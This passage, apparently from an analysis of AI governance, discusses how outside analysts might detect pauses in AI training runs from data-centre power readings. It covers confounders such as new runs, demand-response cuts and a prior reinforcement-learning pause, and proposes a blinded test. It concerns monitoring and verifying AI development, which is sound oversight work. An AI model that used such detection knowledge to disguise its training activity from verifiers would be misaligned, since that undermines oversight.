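- The same measurements from sites that didn't pause, to allow for weather, holidays and changes in demand.

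The power readings before and after a pause may not match even if training resumed in full. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI would not restart the run involved in the incident and would begin a new one instead. A new run could have a different time per step, which would change the frequency of the power fluctuations. An analyst should therefore look for a regular fluctuation that stops and later returns, even if at a different frequency.

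An earlier pause could provide another test, though its boundaries are less definite. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. Kahn dates the pause to late July. Smaller training runs continued and some paused work resumed job by job, while the largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. New monitoring also added roughly 20% to the inference computing it covered, so the same work could have needed more electricity afterwards.

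Innocent explanations for dips in power use will become more common. Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*, reports that OpenAI has promised to reduce electricity use at US campuses it develops directly when extreme weather or other emergencies strain the grid. An analyst who saw power use fall at one of those campuses during a heatwave should check the grid operator's notices before concluding that a training run had stopped.

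Because the September dates are now public, an analyst could easily search many sites until one seemed to fit. In a fairer test, someone else would remove the dates from 13 weeks of power readings, and an analyst who didn't know which weeks they covered would have to identify the day the pause began. A random guess would fall within a day of the right answer about 3% of the time. If the method came that close 60% of the time, an answer within a day would favour the method over guessing by a likelihood ratio of about 18.
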